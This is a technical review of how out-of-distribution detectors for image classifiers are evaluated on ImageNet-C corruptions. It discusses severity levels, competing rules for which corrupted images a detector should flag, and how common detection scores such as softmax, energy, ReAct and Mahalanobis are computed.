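Detector A is better by the same proportion at every severity level. At severity 2 it flags 16 percentage points more of the corrupted images, but at severity 5 the two detectors are practically indistinguishable. Someone who tested only at severity 5 would conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

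Real detectors don't follow this model exactly, but some of BROAD's results bunch together in this way. On Gaussian noise with the ResNet-50, sixteen of the seventeen existing detectors have an AUROC above 94%. The detectors' scores are much more spread out on brightness, so the problem does not affect all four corruptions equally.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues publish no AUROC for severities 1 to 4, so the shape of the curve for these four corruptions is only an expectation. AUROC may not rise steadily with severity. For example, the snow program makes its flakes smaller between severity 4 and severity 5, so a detector that responds to large flakes could do worse at severity 5.

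A second problem is that milder corruptions also cause many errors. The ordinary Inception v3 network that Ford and colleagues tested classified 36.6% of the released Gaussian noise images correctly, averaged over the five severities. Even if it got every image wrong at severity 5, its average accuracy at severities 1 to 4 was at most about 46% (36.6 × 5/4), so it mislabelled more than half of the images at those levels, which BROAD does not include.

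A detector could be most useful at milder levels, such as severity 2 or 3, where an image may look acceptable and still be misclassified. A person would probably notice noise at severity 5. A high AUROC at severity 5 does not show that the detector would catch the milder cases.

### Whether the object is still recognisable

Very strong corruption can also undermine the assumption that the label stays correct. A corrupted picture of a terrier counts as covariate shift only if it still shows a terrier. If nobody could tell what it shows, the label describes the original photograph, not the picture the classifier receives. Flagging such an image is clearly right, but this tests whether the detector can identify missing information, since the classifier can't realistically be expected to classify the image correctly.

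Mu and Gilmer (2019) built *MNIST-C*, a corrupted version of the MNIST set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. For each corruption, they chose a strength that made networks less accurate but left the digit readable, which they checked by looking at the images. A simple network's accuracy fell from 99.22% on the clean digits to an average of 91.21% on the corrupted ones, about eleven times as many errors. Most of those errors were on digits that a person could easily read.

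Their rule keeps the labels correct, but some corruptions still reduce accuracy much more than others. The same network scored 98.26% on shot noise and 56.33% on digits shifted to one side. Brightness was mild only for some networks. The simple network classified 97.32% of the brightened digits correctly, while a network trained to resist adversarial attacks scored 10.36%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

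*SwordBench* applies a similar standard to ImageNet-C and drops severity 5 on the grounds that the damage often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. This is reasonable for a benchmark that tests whether editing a model's internal representation of an image restores the correct answer, since the edit can't work if the object is no longer recognizable. A detection test doesn't need a recognizable object, so the objection is weaker against BROAD.

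The best evidence would be the accuracy of people on the severity-5 images themselves, but there appear to be no published figures. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that snow and blur do not confuse people, without reporting a test of their own images. Several studies of other distorted images come close:

- Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested people and networks on noisy and blurred pictures. People did much better, even against networks with extra training on distorted pictures. Their accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern.
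- *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) reports that people and networks were almost equally accurate on clean images. Networks tuned on distorted images came close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion, but people still did better at the highest ones.
- Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, varied the strength of 14 corruptions continuously instead of in five steps, and tested 7,718 people. They found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier work had suggested.

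Given these results, the ResNet-50's 5.7% on Gaussian noise is a poor guide to how well people would recognize the same images. If the pattern Dodge and Karam found also holds for ImageNet-C, defocus blur impairs human recognition more than noise does, although the ResNet-50 does better on blur.

Classifier accuracy gives a rough lower limit on how much information survives. The ViT labeled 42.1% of the blurred images correctly, whereas guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, so a large share of those images must still contain good evidence of their class. For Gaussian noise, the specially trained network in Ford and colleagues' experiment reached 57% at severity 5, on images that had not gone through JPEG compression. Severity 5 therefore leaves evidence of the class in most noisy images, though some of that evidence may come from the background or from patterns that people would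 not notice.

Recognisability also depends on how specific the label is. A study of human accuracy on these images would need to ask for both the broad category and the exact class, because people can still recognise a dog when the image is too corrupted for them to tell that it is a Norfolk terrier.

### Severity 5 in recent work

Researchers still use severity 5 as the only corrupted condition. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied all fifteen corruptions at that level to test DART, their method for detecting novel classes under changing conditions. They corrupted images of known and novel classes in the same way, and the detector had to flag only the novel ones.

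In that test, stronger corruption makes detection harder. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, the average AUROC of the top softmax probability falls from 86.94% on clean images to 72.81% on corrupted ones. ViM, a detector that uses statistics from the training data, falls from 87.60% to 30.28%, far below the 50% expected by chance, and DART falls from 96.13% to 89.05%.

Severity 5 is probably the easiest of the five levels for BROAD, because the detector has to find the corruption itself and more of it should usually help. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the corruption makes the task harder, so severity 5 is a demanding setting. A reader who sees "maximum severity" in both papers could easily assume that the two tests are equally strict.

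Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, tested every severity, but on a different task. They monitored a stream of images and asked how many a system must see before it can detect a change. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to much smaller images from ten classes.

The monitor starts with 20, 30 or 50 clean images. For each image, it computes the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. It ranks each new image's entropy among the clean images' entropies and accumulates evidence of a shift when the ranks skew high or low. The method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

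At severity 5, with the fifteen corruptions pooled, the images needed to detect the change in 80% of trials were:

| Method | 20 clean images | 30 clean images | 50 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order PRM (their main method) | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| PRM portfolio (a variant that also looks for changes in spread) | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard CTM (an older method) | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| CCTM (an older method) | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

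All four methods used the same entropy scores, so the differences come from how they accumulate evidence. Methods can evidently still differ widely in detection time at severity 5. Kuang and Xia plot detection curves for severities 1 to 4 but do not give the corresponding numbers.

Their mathematics suggests that detection can take longer at milder severity levels. For Order PRM, the signal Δ is the AUROC minus one half. Given enough clean images to start with, their upper bound on the detection time grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ². If the AUROC for single images drops from 90% to 60%, Δ drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and the bound becomes at least sixteen times as large.

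A mild corruption that is nearly invisible in one image can therefore become detectable over a long stream. But Kuang and Xia also prove that a small set of clean images can cap the chance of detection, no matter how long the stream is.

### How to report a severity curve

A severity curve shows how a detector's performance changes from severity 1 to severity 5. It would answer most of the objections to testing at one level, and making one requires little beyond the existing ImageNet-C files:

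1. Use the same photographs at all five severities, and add a separate set of clean photographs as severity 0. The AUROC at severity 0 should be close to 50%. If it isn't, the two clean sets differ in some way that will also distort the other results.
2. Report the classifier's accuracy next to the AUROC at every level, separately for each corruption and each classifier.
3. Choose one threshold on clean images, for example the one that flags 5% of them, and keep it fixed. Report the share of images flagged at each severity, because this shows differences that AUROC compresses near 100%.
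4. Plot the AUROC a second time, against the share of clean accuracy that the classifier has kept instead of against the severity number.

The second plot makes different corruptions easier to compare. The ViT keeps about half of its accuracy under both blur and noise at severity 5, so these two can be compared directly. It keeps 89% under brightness at severity 5, so brightness should be compared with a much milder level of noise. If a detector still does worse on brightness in that comparison, the loss of accuracy is no longer a good explanation.

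Averaging the AUROC over the five severities gives a single number per corruption, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged errors. Dividing by AlexNet's result, as they did, is unnecessary because an AUROC of 50% means chance for every corruption. The average should appear alongside the curve, since a detector that fails at severity 1 and one that fails at severity 5 could have the same average.

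It would also help to show people a few hundred images from each severity level and report how many they can identify. This would be a fairly easy way to settle whether objects are still recognisable at severity 5, at least for broad categories such as "dog".

Testing all five severities takes a modest amount of computing time. The four corruptions would make 20 sets of images instead of four, or 100,000 images instead of 20,000 if each set has 5,000. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that thirteen of the seventeen existing detectors add at most 23% to classification time. The slowest, CADet, takes about five times as long as classification alone, so researchers with little computing time could run it on fewer photographs.

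## Deciding which corrupted images a detector must flag

To compute an AUROC, someone has to sort the test images into those that a detector should flag and those that it should leave alone. This is easy for photographs of unknown objects but not for a brightened photograph of a terrier, and researchers use three different rules:

- **Distribution shift detection:** flag every corrupted image.
- **Failure detection:** flag every image that the classifier mislabels, whether or not it is corrupted.
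- **Full-spectrum detection:** flag only images of unknown classes, and leave corrupted photographs of known classes alone.

### The case for each rule

BROAD's main results use distribution shift detection, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues define as identifying corrupted images whatever the classifier predicts. In earlier work on the detection method Generalized ODIN, Hsu and colleagues (2020) also counted changes in appearance, along with new classes, as shifts to detect.

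The rule's main attraction is that its target is a plain fact, since whether somebody ran the brightness program on a photograph doesn't depend on the classifier. A harmless shift can also be worth detecting. Guille-Escuret and colleagues make this point about adversarial attacks, where detecting a failed attempt can help security. Overexposure, though not an attack, may be an early sign of a failing camera.

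In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue for failure detection, which tests whether a detector flags the images a classifier gets wrong. They point out that most papers on out-of-distribution detection say they want to catch a classifier's errors, but then test whether a detector can recognise a different dataset. They also argue that under covariate shift there is no objective way to decide what counts as an outlier. For example, a classifier that separates apes from bears may be shown an ape of a breed that was not in its training photographs. People can disagree about whether that ape is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier called it a bear. Testing against an outlier label also rewards a detector for accepting ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

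*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), by Joris Guérin and colleagues, gives the rule a compact definition. The scope of a classifier *f* is the set of inputs that it labels correctly,

D_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where Ω(*x*) is the true label. A perfect monitor outputs 0 for every input in the scope and 1 for every other input. Two classifiers that make different mistakes therefore need different monitors. Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD dataset, also count Averly and Chao (2023) among the advocates of failure detection.

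Full-spectrum detection was proposed in 2022, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) added it to a widely used benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They argue that a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, and that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call it something unknown. They also point out that a system usually withholds its answer on a flagged image or treats that answer as unreliable, so flagging corrupted images discards correct answers.

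That cost is large for brightness and small for Gaussian noise, where the ResNet-50 has few correct answers to lose.

### One thousand brightened photographs

Out of 1,000 photographs brightened at severity 5, the ResNet-50 gets about 556 right and 444 wrong. The table applies the three rules to four invented alarms. A hit is a flag on an image that the detector should flag, a miss is a failure to flag such an image, and a false alarm is a flag on any other image.

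| Alarm | Distribution shift detection | Failure detection | Full-spectrum detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brightness alarm:** flags all 1,000 | 1,000 hits | 444 hits, 556 false alarms | 1,000 false alarms |
| **Mistake alarm:** flags the 444 mislabelled images | 444 hits, 556 misses | 444 hits | 444 false alarms |
| **New-class alarm:** flags none, since every object is a known one | 1,000 misses | 444 misses | no hits, misses or false alarms |
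| **Imperfect mistake alarm:** flags 400 mislabelled and 100 correctly labelled images | 500 hits, 500 misses | 400 hits, 44 misses, 100 false alarms | 500 false alarms |

Under distribution shift detection, the brightness alarm is perfect and the new-class alarm is as bad as possible. Under full-spectrum detection, these results are reversed. The imperfect mistake alarm would be quite useful for catching errors, but under distribution shift detection it misses half of the images it should flag.

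The rules also differ on clean images. The ResNet-50 mislabels about 258 of 1,000 clean photographs. Flagging these errors is correct under failure detection but a false alarm under the other two rules. In a mixture of 1,000 clean and 1,000 brightened photographs, a detector should flag 1,000 images under distribution shift detection, 702 under failure detection and none under full-spectrum detection.

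The choice between flagging every corrupted image and flagging only the mislabeled ones matters more for some corruptions and classifiers than for others. The ResNet-50 mislabels 943 of 1,000 images with Gaussian noise, so the two rules disagree about only 57 images. They disagree about 761 for the ViT with brightness, where it mislabels only 239.

### What BROAD's error detection leaves out

BROAD's second scoring rule, error detection, sounds like failure detection but is more lenient. It compares corrupted images that the classifier mislabels with clean images that it labels correctly. In the mixture of 2,000 photographs, it compares 444 brightened images with 742 clean ones, and leaves out the 556 correctly labelled brightened images and the 258 mislabelled clean ones.

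Leaving out the 556 brightened images that the classifier gets right is the serious problem, because a detector then isn't penalized for flagging them. The brightness alarm can't distinguish them from the brightened images the classifier gets wrong, yet it scores 100%, because all 444 misclassified images in the test are bright and none of the 742 correctly classified ones are.

A stricter test stays within the corrupted set and asks whether mislabelled images score as more abnormal than correctly labelled ones:

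AUROC within the corrupted set = P(*S*(mislabelled, corrupted) > *S*(correctly labelled, corrupted)),

where *S* is the detection score. All of the images are equally corrupted in the sense that they went through the same program, so recognising the corruption no longer helps.

The next table gives the AUROC of each perfect alarm in five comparisons. Each alarm gives a score of 1 to the images it flags and 0 to the rest. For such a yes-or-no score, the AUROC is 50% plus half the difference between the shares flagged in the two groups. The full-spectrum row adds 1,000 uncorrupted photographs of unknown objects, because there would otherwise be no images to flag under that rule.

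| Comparison | Should be flagged | Should not be flagged | Brightness alarm | Mistake alarm | New-class alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift detection | 1,000 brightened | 1,000 clean | 100% | 59% | 50% |
| BROAD's error detection | 444 brightened, mislabelled | 742 clean, correctly labelled | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Failure detection, clean and brightened together | 702 mislabelled | 1,298 correctly labelled | 60% | 100% | 50% |
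| Failure detection within the brightened set | 444 mislabelled | 556 correctly labelled | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Full-spectrum detection | 1,000 of unknown classes | 1,000 clean and 1,000 brightened | 25% | 82% | 100% |

Both versions of failure detection can distinguish the brightness alarm from the mistake alarm, but BROAD's error detection cannot. The brightness alarm still scores 60% on the mixture because brightened images are more likely to be misclassified than clean ones, so brightness is weak evidence of a mistake.

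Error detection would make sense for new classes. Jaeger and colleagues recommend leaving out misclassified in-distribution images when testing on new classes, so that the result reflects the new classes alone. The test then compares new-class images with correctly classified in-distribution ones. This comparison omits nothing important, because a classifier cannot label an unknown object correctly. Corruptions differ because classifiers still label many corrupted images correctly, and BROAD's comparison excludes those images.

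Error detection on corrupted images includes some errors that the corruption did not cause, although Guille-Escuret and colleagues say it focuses solely on errors introduced by the shift. Some of the 444 mislabelled photographs would have been mislabelled without any brightening, perhaps because they show a terrier that looks like another breed. Going by the clean accuracy, there could be as many as 258 of these, which would leave only 186 errors caused by the brightening. For adversarial attacks, Guille-Escuret and colleagues do require that the classifier labelled the original image correctly. The same condition would be easy to apply to corruptions, since every corrupted image has a clean original.

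They also report that detectors rank similarly under distribution shift detection and error detection, and suggest there may be no need to sacrifice one goal for the other. Some of that agreement comes from the design of the test, since a detector scores better under both rules by separating corrupted images from clean ones. On brightness, where the classifier is right most often, the agreement is fairly poor. With the ResNet-50, the maximum softmax probability (the classifier's confidence in its top answer) ranks thirteenth of the seventeen existing detectors under distribution shift detection and second under error detection.

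The comparison within the corrupted set requires only the scores and predictions already computed for BROAD. It should appear next to the comparison on the full mixture, because a detector could rank mistakes well among bright images and among clean ones while giving all bright images much higher scores. A single threshold would then work badly for at least one of the two groups.

### Simple confidence does best at finding mistakes

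Jaeger and colleagues tested detectors from several research traditions on the same failure detection task. Their tests included all fifteen corruptions at all five severities, applied to the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The maximum softmax probability, the simplest method they tried, performed best overall.

They score detectors with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), because AUROC alone can reward a detection method that makes the classifier worse. Some methods change how the classifier is trained. If this adds many obvious mistakes, the detector's job gets easier and its AUROC goes up. To compute AURC, one discards images in order, starting with those the detector scores as most suspicious, records the error rate among the remaining images, and averages this rate over all cut-offs. A lower AURC is better.

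The best and worst plausible values for 1,000 brightened images are easy to calculate. If a detector ranks the images at random, the ResNet-50's error rate stays at about 44.4% however many are discarded, so the AURC is 44.4%. If the detector ranks every mistake as more suspicious than every correct answer, the error rate is zero until more than 55.6% of the images are kept, and then rises. The average is

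0.444 − 0.556 × ln(1/0.556) = 0.118, or 11.8%.

For the ViT, the same calculations give 23.9% and 3.1%. A better detector or a better classifier can therefore reduce the total number of undetected mistakes, and AURC reflects both. BROAD's detectors work on classifiers that are already trained, so AUROC is less misleading there, as long as the right comparison is made.

Yang and colleagues provide the most relevant results for ImageNet-C. They tested nine detectors on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, which they checked by hand to exclude objects from ImageNet-1K classes. They scored the detectors on two tasks, averaging over thirteen convolutional networks. For failure detection, a detector had to flag all the ImageNet-OOD images and the corrupted images that the network mislabelled. For new-class detection, it had to flag only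 the ImageNet-OOD images and accept all the corrupted ones.

| Detector | AUROC, failure detection | AUROC, new-class detection |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.8% | 55.5% |
| Max-Logit | 76.9% | 52.3% |
| Energy | 75.5% | 51.5% |
| Max-Cosine | 73.5% | 55.4% |
| ViM | 70.7% | 46.4% |
| ASH-B | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| ReAct | 60.2% | 41.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 57.1% | 43.6% |
| KNN | 51.9% | 39.7% |

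No newer detector beats the maximum softmax probability at failure detection. This test is also harder than BROAD's error detection, because it penalizes detectors that give high scores to corrupted images the network labels correctly. It still doesn't compare only corrupted images with each other, because the detector must also flag images from new classes.

Yang and colleagues also examined why a detector can get better at finding new classes but worse at finding mistakes. Using clean ImageNet photographs in place of the corrupted ones, they compared the maximum softmax probability with Max-Logit, which uses the classifier's largest raw output before softmax. Max-Logit is slightly better at new-class detection (80.5% against 79.8%) but worse at failure detection (84.1% against 86.9%). The two methods rank the new-class images almost identically. Max-Logit's advantage comes from giving more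 normal scores to ImageNet photographs that the classifier mislabels, which helps when those photographs count as in-distribution but hurts when the aim is to catch errors.

### What happens when corrupted images count as normal

The best result in the table's right-hand column is 55.5%, barely above chance. Several detectors fall well below 50%, which means they tend to give a higher out-of-distribution score to a corrupted photograph of a known object than to an ordinary photograph of an unknown one.

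In one example from Yang and colleagues, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich was enough to make three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) rate it less normal, although a ResNet-50 still classified it correctly. Before the zoom, the network was nearly 100% confident, and all three detectors rated the photograph more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the zoom, the network was still 98% confident, but ViM and ReAct rated the photograph more normal than only about 61% of those images, and Energy 84%. When the network's own confidence was used as the score, the zoomed photograph still rated more normal than over 95% of them.

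Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. Their standard test uses 45,000 clean ImageNet validation images as the in-distribution set. The full-spectrum version adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C and all of ImageNet-R (objects in other styles, such as drawings) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), all from known classes. The unknown-class images stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the added in-distribution images.

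On the harder sets of unknown classes, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability with a ResNet-50 falls from 76.02% to 60.79%. Most of the other detectors also lose more than ten percentage points. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups, loses the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%.

Corruptions account for only part of this drop, and severity 5 corruptions account for even less. Zhang and colleagues sampled the 10,000 ImageNet-C images evenly from all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so only about 533 of them come from BROAD's four combinations. The drop shows that detectors react to changes in appearance in general, but we can't use it to estimate the effect of brightness or snow at maximum severity.

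Training a classifier with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each photograph, can recover some of the loss. AugMix raises the full-spectrum AUROC of the SHE detector from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best result on the harder sets. Since AugMix was designed to make classifiers more robust, this suggests that robustness and full-spectrum detection can improve together.

More recent detectors still have the problem. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) replace the values in a late layer with average values from the training data, while keeping their order from largest to smallest. With a ResNet-50, averaged over five sets of unknown classes, their method has an AUROC of 86.55% in the standard test and 70.25% in the full-spectrum test. The AUROC of the energy score, which combines all the classifier's raw outputs, falls from 84.03%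 to 66.67%. The best method in their full-spectrum comparison is a version of ASH, at 76.25%.

The maximum softmax probability reaches 67.71% in the same comparison, slightly ahead of energy, although it trails energy by about 2.5 points in the standard test. A lead of that size on clean photographs evidently does not reliably carry over when image quality varies.

Full-spectrum detection also has a weakness, because a detector could score perfectly and still accept many images that the classifier gets wrong. The ResNet-50's accuracy is 76.18% on the standard in-distribution set but only 54.35% on the enlarged one, so it misclassifies almost half of the images that a detector is supposed to accept.

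### Responding only to shifts that affect the classifier

A detector could also be designed to ignore harmless changes from the start. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine two pieces of information: the direction in which the data have shifted and the directions in which the model's output is sensitive. Their central formula is

*S*(*p*, *q*) = −E_*q*[∇*f*(*X*) · ∇log(*q*(*X*)/*p*(*X*))].

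Here *p* is the density of the training data, *q* is the density of the test data, and *f* is an output of the model, such as the probability of one class. The gradient ∇*f* measures how the output changes when each input value changes slightly. The other gradient gives the direction of the shift. If the two are at right angles everywhere, their product is zero and a shift of any size goes undetected. The same quantity can be computed from test images and a model of the training data, so *q* does not have to be known.

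Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with a network trained to compute *x*₂ − *x*₁ from two numbers. Adding the same amount to both numbers leaves the correct answer unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other changes it a lot. When they shifted the data by the same distance in many directions, the network's error and the TASTE score rose and fell together, while a score based only on how unusual the data were stayed nearly constant. On handwritten digits, accuracy and the TASTE score changed when they rotated the digit but not when they slid it across the picture.

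A perfect version of this method would ignore added brightness in photographs where it doesn't affect the classifier's output. This is similar to failure detection but not the same, because brightening could lower the probability of "Norfolk terrier" from 95% to 60% without changing the answer, and a classifier can be wrong about a clean photograph.

The evidence on corruptions is modest so far. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruption types, TASTE has an AUROC of 61.9%, against 62.6% for the energy score. These figures measure how well each method separates corrupted from ordinary images, so a method scores lower when it correctly ignores a harmless corruption. It would be fairer to score TASTE on whether it flags the images the classifier mislabels, since that is its purpose. Kozyra and Reinert's ImageNet experiments cover adversarial attacks and unfamiliar datasets but not ImageNet-C.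 They also caution that their guarantees apply to averages over many inputs and do not ensure reliable detection for each one.

### Matching the rule to the use

Distribution shift detection suits people who maintain cameras and need a sensor fault alarm. An overexposed picture is a reason to check the camera even if the classifier still labels it correctly, because the fault may get worse and other software may depend on the same pictures. A fault usually affects a series of pictures, so the alarm can collect evidence over time, as Kuang and Xia's monitor does, instead of judging each picture separately. It may not need the classifier, since counting pure white pixels could reveal overexposure.

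Failure detection is the right rule when a person reviews the flagged images and the classifier handles the rest. If the detector flagged every brightened photograph, the reviewer would have to look at all 1,000 to correct 444 mistakes. A good failure detector avoids most of the unnecessary reviews and also catches errors on clean photographs. Because reviewers have limited time, the most useful figure is the share of mistakes caught for a given number of reviews, measured on the mixture of clean and corrupted images that the system will receive.

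Guille-Escuret and colleagues included corruptions on the grounds that detection matters where robustness is difficult. Failure detection fits that reason best, so it would have been a more natural choice than distribution shift detection for BROAD's headline results on corruptions.

**Discovery of new classes.** Full-spectrum detection suits a wildlife survey meant to find species missing from the classifier's list. Flagging a brightened picture of a known species wastes an expert's time. ImageNet-C can't test this by itself, because none of its images shows an unknown class. The test needs photographs of unknown species for the detector to flag, and both clean and corrupted photographs of known species for it to accept. Some of the unknown species should also be photographed in bad light or snow. Otherwise, the detector could do well by accepting every poor picture.

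## Computing the detection scores

Whichever rule researchers use to decide which images a detector should flag, the scores stay the same, so they only need to compute them once. BROAD's detectors are post-hoc, so they leave the trained classifier unchanged. The procedure has five steps:

1. Load the classifier and switch it to evaluation mode. This matters for the ResNet-50, whose batch normalisation layers rescale its internal values. In evaluation mode they use averages stored during training. In training mode they would use the averages of the current batch of images, which could partly cancel a change that the whole batch shares, such as added brightness.
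2. Compute any reference values that the detector needs from clean images, such as the average features of each class.
3. Pass the clean and corrupted images through the classifier with the same preprocessing. Store the predicted class, the raw outputs and any internal values that the detector uses.
4. Compute one detection score per image.
5. For each corruption separately, compare its scores with those of the clean images and compute the AUROC.

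Before computing the AUROC, researchers should fix whether higher values of each score indicate in-distribution or out-of-distribution images. Reversing a score after seeing an AUROC of 30% would raise the AUROC to 70%, but only by using the test labels to choose the direction.

The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features, *h*. The last layer multiplies them by a weight matrix *W* and adds a constant for each class, *b*, to produce 1,000 logits, *z* = *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*. Softmax turns the logits into the probabilities *p*.

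### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detectors use only the logits or the probabilities. With the signs set so that a higher score means a more abnormal image, the three main ones are:

- **Maximum softmax probability:** −max *p*ᵢ
- **Maximum logit:** −max *z*ᵢ
- **Energy:** −log Σ exp(*z*ᵢ)

These scores can differ on which of two images is more abnormal. In an invented example with three classes, a clean photograph clearly shows a terrier, but the classifier can't easily tell two similar breeds apart. A noisy photograph gives the classifier little evidence for any class.

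| | Clean photograph | Noisy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for Norfolk terrier | 10 | 4 |
| Logit for Norwich terrier | 9 | 1 |
| Logit for snowplough | 1 | 0 |
| Highest probability | 73.1% | 93.6% |
| Softmax score | −0.731 | −0.936 |
| Maximum logit score | −10 | −4 |
| Energy score | −10.31 | −4.07 |

The clean photograph is more abnormal by the softmax score, but the noisy one is more abnormal by energy and the maximum logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged but lower the energy by 5.

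The energy ranking is the right one for detecting noise, but the softmax ranking could be better for failure detection, because the classifier may well have confused the two breeds in the clean photograph.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe a network trained on CIFAR-10 that assigned a top probability of 1.0 to an ordinary test image and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, a much clearer difference. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the top logit. For abnormal images the energy tends to be higher and the top logit lower, so these differences partly cancel out.

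Liu and colleagues also argue that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training data, because training lowers the energy of the training images. But the training loss does not guarantee that familiar images end up with low energy. It depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit of an image would change its energy without changing the loss. Whether familiar images do have low energy has to be tested by experiment.

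Averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score raised the AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%, but the practical gain was larger. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it reduced the share of abnormal images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%.

Yang and colleagues note that output-based scores rely on abnormal images producing weaker activations. Severe blur, noise and snow should have this effect, while brightness often changes the logits only a little. Because these scores respond to a corruption roughly to the extent that it weakens the classifier's evidence, they are fairly good at finding the classifier's mistakes but poor at detecting harmless corruptions.

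### Changing the input or the activations

ODIN, introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), modifies the softmax score in two ways. It divides the logits by a large number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. It also changes every input value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ log *p*_max(*x*; *T*)).

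The detection score is the negative of the classifier's top probability for *x*′. The reasoning is that the step producing *x*′ tends to raise the classifier's confidence more for normal images than for abnormal ones.

The temperature has a larger effect than it may seem. When *T* is large, the top probability among *C* classes is approximately

(1/*C*) × (1 + (*z*_max − *z*_mean)/*T*),

so ODIN ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. In the terrier example, this difference is 3.33 for the clean photograph and 2.33 for the noisy one. Without the change to the input, ODIN would therefore agree with energy that the noisy photograph is more abnormal. The change itself is far too small to undo a corruption. BROAD uses ε = 0.0014, while the severity-5 noise has a standard deviation of 0.38.

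ReAct, DICE and ASH instead change the calculation near the end of the network, and usually then compute the energy. *ReAct* (2021) replaces every feature value above a limit *c* with *c*. The limit is set from clean images, for example at the 90th percentile of their feature values.

ReAct's cap on activations helps if an abnormal image produces a few very large ones. Suppose a logit is the sum of three features, which are (2, 2, 2) for a clean image and (0, 0, 6) for a noisy one. Both logits are 6. With a limit of 3, the clean image's logit stays at 6 and the noisy image's drops to 3, so the energy score can separate them. If blur reduces the features to (1, 1, 1), the limit changes nothing, and ReAct has no advantage over plain energy.

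DICE removes connections in the last layer instead of limiting features. It computes each weight's average contribution to its class's logit over clean training images, then keeps only the weights with the largest contributions. This should help detect noisy images if noise activates many features that normally contribute little, but it should help less with brightness, where the usual features stay active.

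ASH sets each image's smallest activations in a late layer to zero. One variant leaves the rest unchanged, while others rescale them or make them all equal. With the ViT, ASH has the same AUROC as plain energy on all four corruptions in BROAD, so changing the activations evidently made practically no difference there.

Limiting the largest feature values, as ReAct does, and deleting the smallest, as ASH does, can both improve detection. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain this by looking for the transformation that best separates normal from abnormal features under different assumptions. The resulting transformation limits large values when their method strongly compresses the features, which they found useful for noisier data. It deletes small values when abnormal features have a heavier-tailed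 distribution, meaning that extreme values are more common. Neither step is best for every kind of abnormal image, and a single setting may not suit all four corruptions.

### GradNorm

GradNorm asks how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to make the classifier's probabilities equal for all classes. It computes the gradient of the difference between the actual probabilities and equal ones, and adds up the absolute values. For the last layer, this simplifies to

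(Σ |*h*ᵢ|) × (Σ |*p*ⱼ − 1/*C*|).

One factor measures the total size of the features, and the other measures how far the probabilities are from equal. Both tend to be large for normal images, so the detection score is the negative of their product.

Blur should lower both factors by weakening the features and making the classifier less certain. Noise and snow may be harder to detect if they activate extra features, because the feature total could stay high even as confidence falls. Brightness often leaves both factors nearly unchanged.

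### Distance from the training features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest class:

*D*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*h* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary, individually and together, within the classes. Strictly speaking, *D* is a squared distance.

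The covariance matters because some features vary much more than others. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to *D* in the first feature and 100 in the second. A corruption can therefore produce a high score by slightly changing a feature that hardly varies among clean photographs.

The standard method computes distances at several layers and learns their weights from examples of abnormal images. To avoid using such examples, Guille-Escuret and colleagues test the distance after the first block of layers, the distance at the last layer, and the equally weighted average across all layers. In the ResNet-50, later layers tend to influence this average more because they have more features and so tend to have larger distances.

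The ViT scores are computed from only the class token, an extra element that collects information from the image patches for the final answer. After the first block, the token has collected information from the patches only once, so a first-block score from the ViT may contain less information about texture than one from the ResNet-50.

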